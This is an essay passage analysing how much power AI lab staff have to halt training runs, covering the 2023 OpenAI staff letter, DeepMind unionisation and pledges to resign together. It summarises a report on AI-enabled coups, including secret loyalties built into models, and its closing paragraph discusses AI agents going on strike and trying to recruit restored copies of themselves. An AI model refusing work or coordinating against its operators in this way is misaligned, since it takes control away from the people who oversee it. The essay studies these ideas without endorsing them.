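Technicians replace broken machines. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 289 interruptions caused by faults in chips or other machine parts. The run used 2,048 machines with eight chips each, so if each fault had permanently disabled a different machine, the cluster would have lost 14% of its machines. Meta could have carried on with spares or rearranged the run to use fewer chips. A fault in the cooling or power supply is more dangerous because it could shut down a whole hall. But technicians' skills are fairly common in other industries, so a laboratory could replace technicians sooner than training engineers.

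The cloud provider has more power over a run in progress. OpenAI doesn't name the Microsoft Azure engineers who supported GPT-4's training, so nobody outside can calculate N − k + 1 for them. Even if no engineer refused to work, Microsoft's managers could cut off the computers, as long as someone carried out the order. The two companies' staff were also not entirely separate. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes an agreement that let Microsoft place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would then be a Microsoft employee.

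Annotators matter mainly after pretraining. OpenAI had annotators compare answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts, and it relied on people's judgements in reinforcement learning. It credits the managers of this work by name but not the annotators. If the annotators had all refused to work, the base model would have been unaffected, and OpenAI could have hired others for the simpler tasks. GPT-4 itself already did some of this work, grading answers against written rules during its safety training. Specialists who write difficult problems in law or medicine would be harder to replace.

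The maintainers of PyTorch or JAX can do very little to disrupt a run that has started, because the laboratory already has a copy of the code. For the next run, the laboratory might have to fix bugs and adapt the software to new chips itself. That would be a burden for a company as small as Magic, but a minor nuisance for Google, whose own engineers wrote JAX.

A large group of workers can have little power to stop a training run. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports a strike vote by officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, including Google and Meta. The officers work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas. They far outnumber the people who can run pretraining at those companies, but a training job on a distant cluster doesn't depend on who guards the office. They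 could affect it only indirectly, for instance if engineers refused to cross a picket line and also refused to work from home.

### Leverage or weakness

If only a few specialists are essential, each might have a great deal of power. Brookings' *Researchers United*, written by a venture capitalist in early 2025, takes this view and calls laboratory staff society's first and last line of defence. An accomplished technologist had told the writer that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The paper argues that executives have to listen when these people object, because the skills take years to learn and laboratories can't quickly recruit others who have them. The writer expects their power to grow as the technology becomes more powerful.

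If the figure of 100 is taken literally, the number of refusals needed to stop a run depends heavily on whether the laboratory can hire replacements. A laboratory that employs ten of these people and needs five would lose its run if six refused. If it could hire any of the other 90, 96 of the 100 would have to refuse. The writer also says the number of such people had already grown, and Moonshot, Magic and Mirendil have since shown that many more teams can pretrain a large model.

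The Brookings writer accepts that there may be no employee who can stop a release alone, that executives control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign in protest. The writer therefore wants staff to organise, for example by electing a representative to the company's board.

The opposite view is that a few people are easy to bribe, watch or replace. In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leaders. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that others adopt without noticing the loyalty. A small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and gain an enormous advantage in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

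All three become easier if few people are needed to make the models. Whoever wants a run to finish has to keep only as many people as the run needs, while those who want to stop it have to win over nearly all the rest. Paying five people $75 million each a year, the top of what Meta reportedly offered, would cost $375 million a year, about the same as running 200,000 chips for 39 days at $2 per chip-hour. An employer could also get to know five people well enough to choose the loyal ones and notice when one began to have doubts.

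A larger workforce makes a secret plot more likely to be exposed, even when it makes a successful strike harder. It may take 20 people to stop a run but only one to tell the public about it. If each person who knew of a plot had a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a team of five would expose it 41% of the time and a team of 24 would do so 92% of the time.

Which view is right depends on what the employer wants. Finishing a run takes few of the qualified people, so refusal gives staff little power and the pessimists have the better case. Producing a better model than every rival takes many more, so staff have more power over a company's future models than over the one it is training. If Google had 200 people in pretraining and needed 150 of them to stay ahead, 51 refusals would make it fall behind. The 150 is made up, and there would be no sharp threshold, since losing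 40 people would hurt too.

### The OpenAI staff letter

The one large test of this power came in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday the 17th, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, left as well. On Monday, staff began circulating a letter to the board, threatening to quit unless it resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that about 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by that afternoon. By the end of the day, the letter had 747 signatures, equal to 97% of the company's 770 staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

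The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back. The directors held out at first, but Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Agreement by 97% of staff would exceed every threshold in the GPT-4 tables. If the people who didn't sign were spread evenly through the company, a group of 24 would have included fewer than one of them on average. The signatures show that near-unanimity is possible within a day, even among hundreds of highly paid people.

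Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to believe, because employees could have walked out on Monday without losing their wealth or their work. By the morning after the dismissal, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary for Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. It was also prepared to take over their OpenAI shares, which one co-founder estimated would cost about $25 billion. If all 770 employees had left, the average would have been more than $30 million each.

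Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, confirmed this in court in 2026. She testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", according to Luciano-Adams. She also said that Microsoft's offer had changed the directors' view of how best to pursue OpenAI's mission. If the staff could continue the same work at Microsoft, a board that let them go would lose its influence over the technology without slowing it down.

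Nadella had commercial reasons for making the offer. He testified that a mass departure would have been very bad for both companies, and Courthouse News reported that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. Microsoft also had what the staff would need, and Nadella had boasted in 2023 that it had the people, the computers and the data.

The letter is strong evidence that staff can decide who runs a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that they can stop it from training models. Nobody stopped work, and the signatories were offering to do the same work for someone else. Staff also had support from investors, who were pressing the board, and from several executives who signed, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, was by then promising to help reunite the company. The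 board had almost nobody left to give orders to. A chief executive with the support of the investors and the cloud provider would be much harder to defeat.

### Refusing with nowhere else to go

People who object to a model itself usually can't expect a rival to pay them for not building it. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a forum post, describes the risks and legal limits they face in the United States. Many researchers are on visas tied to their jobs, and many hold very valuable shares that they would forfeit by leaving. Employers can permanently replace people who strike over pay and conditions. Team leaders may count as supervisors, whom the law excludes from unions, and employers don't have to bargain over business strategy.

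The post's writer suggests a public pledge instead. Employees would agree to resign together if their company crossed certain lines, and a third party would keep their names secret while telling the employer how many had signed. This would help with the hardest part of getting enough people to refuse, which is that the nineteenth person achieves nothing without a twentieth. The writer mentions Callisto, a system that passes on reports of sexual assault only when enough people have accused the same person. Similarly, a pledge could take effect only once it had enough signatures to stop the run.

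Choosing the lines would be difficult. Few people would give up millions of dollars over a minor breach, but by the time a serious one occurred, refusing to work might come too late to matter. A company could also try to continue without technically crossing the lines. One reader commented that union contracts can already address several of the other obstacles through strike funds, protection for unvested shares and clauses on immigration. The writer became more hopeful about a union after the labour lawyer Matt Bruenig disagreed with the post's pessimism.

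Staff at Google DeepMind in London are campaigning to unionize, and their plans include "research strikes", in which people would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that the campaign began in earnest after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Among the members of one union at the company, 98% backed the bid. The campaigners also want each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

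In November the unions asked a government committee to order a ballot of roughly 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) puts the number at 1,200 and says a vote is coming soon. DeepMind has argued that a union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which projects people work on.

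Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the company's military contracts, told Steinhorn that systems like Gemini need constant maintenance and that the laboratories "cannot afford strikes". That may be true of products and research, but it is less convincing for a training run, because the five people on the rota that Feinberg described for Gemini 2.0 Flash worked in Paris and Mountain View. A strike confined to London would not have removed any of them, although it could have delayed the next model by taking away people who design recipes and run experiments.

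Google's staff have helped reverse a company decision before. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a military contract, and several resigned. Google eventually gave up the contract. In 2026 more than 600 signed a letter against the Pentagon deal, but Google kept it. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and spending on AI had weakened their position. One DeepMind researcher said that the staff's power had never been very direct, and that they had succeeded by making a project more trouble than it was worth. That kind of pressure needs far fewer people than a blocking group does.

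Some of the staff in London want to organise before automation makes them replaceable. *AI safety has 12 months left*, another forum post, similarly argues that safety researchers' threats to leave work only if the laboratory has no other way to solve the problem their departure would cause. AI agents like those at Mirendil reduce k, the number of people the run needs, and each person no longer needed adds one to the number who must refuse. If agents could do the whole job, k would be zero and the formula would give N + 1, so the run would continue even if all N people refused.

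The agents might then be the only workers left who could refuse. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line* (2026) finds that their position is weaker than that of OpenAI's staff in 2023. They are bad at coordinating, and a company could respond to a strike by restoring them from an earlier backup. The strikers would then have to persuade the restored copies to join them or rely on people to help.
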